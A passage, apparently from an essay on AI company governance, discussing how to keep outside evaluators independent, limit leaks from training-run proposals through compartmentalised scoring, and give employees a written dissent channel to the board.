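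Outside evaluators face less pressure from colleagues, but they depend on the company for access and sometimes for money. The AI Futures Project proposes that a government appoint several assessors and combine their estimates using the same weights for every company, so that a company gains less by winning over one of them. A company acting alone can get part of this benefit by appointing evaluators for a fixed term and letting only the board dismiss them.

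Leaks are a harder problem, because a rival could learn a lot from a proposal that gives the date, size and purpose of a training run. The scoring method reduces the risk, since a reviewer who judges one consideration needs only the evidence for it. Someone assessing whether the safety team can use 60,000 chips doesn't need to know how the new training method works. The decider and the board committee still have to see everything, so the company can't eliminate the risk.

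Secrecy can lead to leaks. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of compute mostly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Employees have less reason to take a complaint to the press if they can send a written dissent to the board and get an answer.
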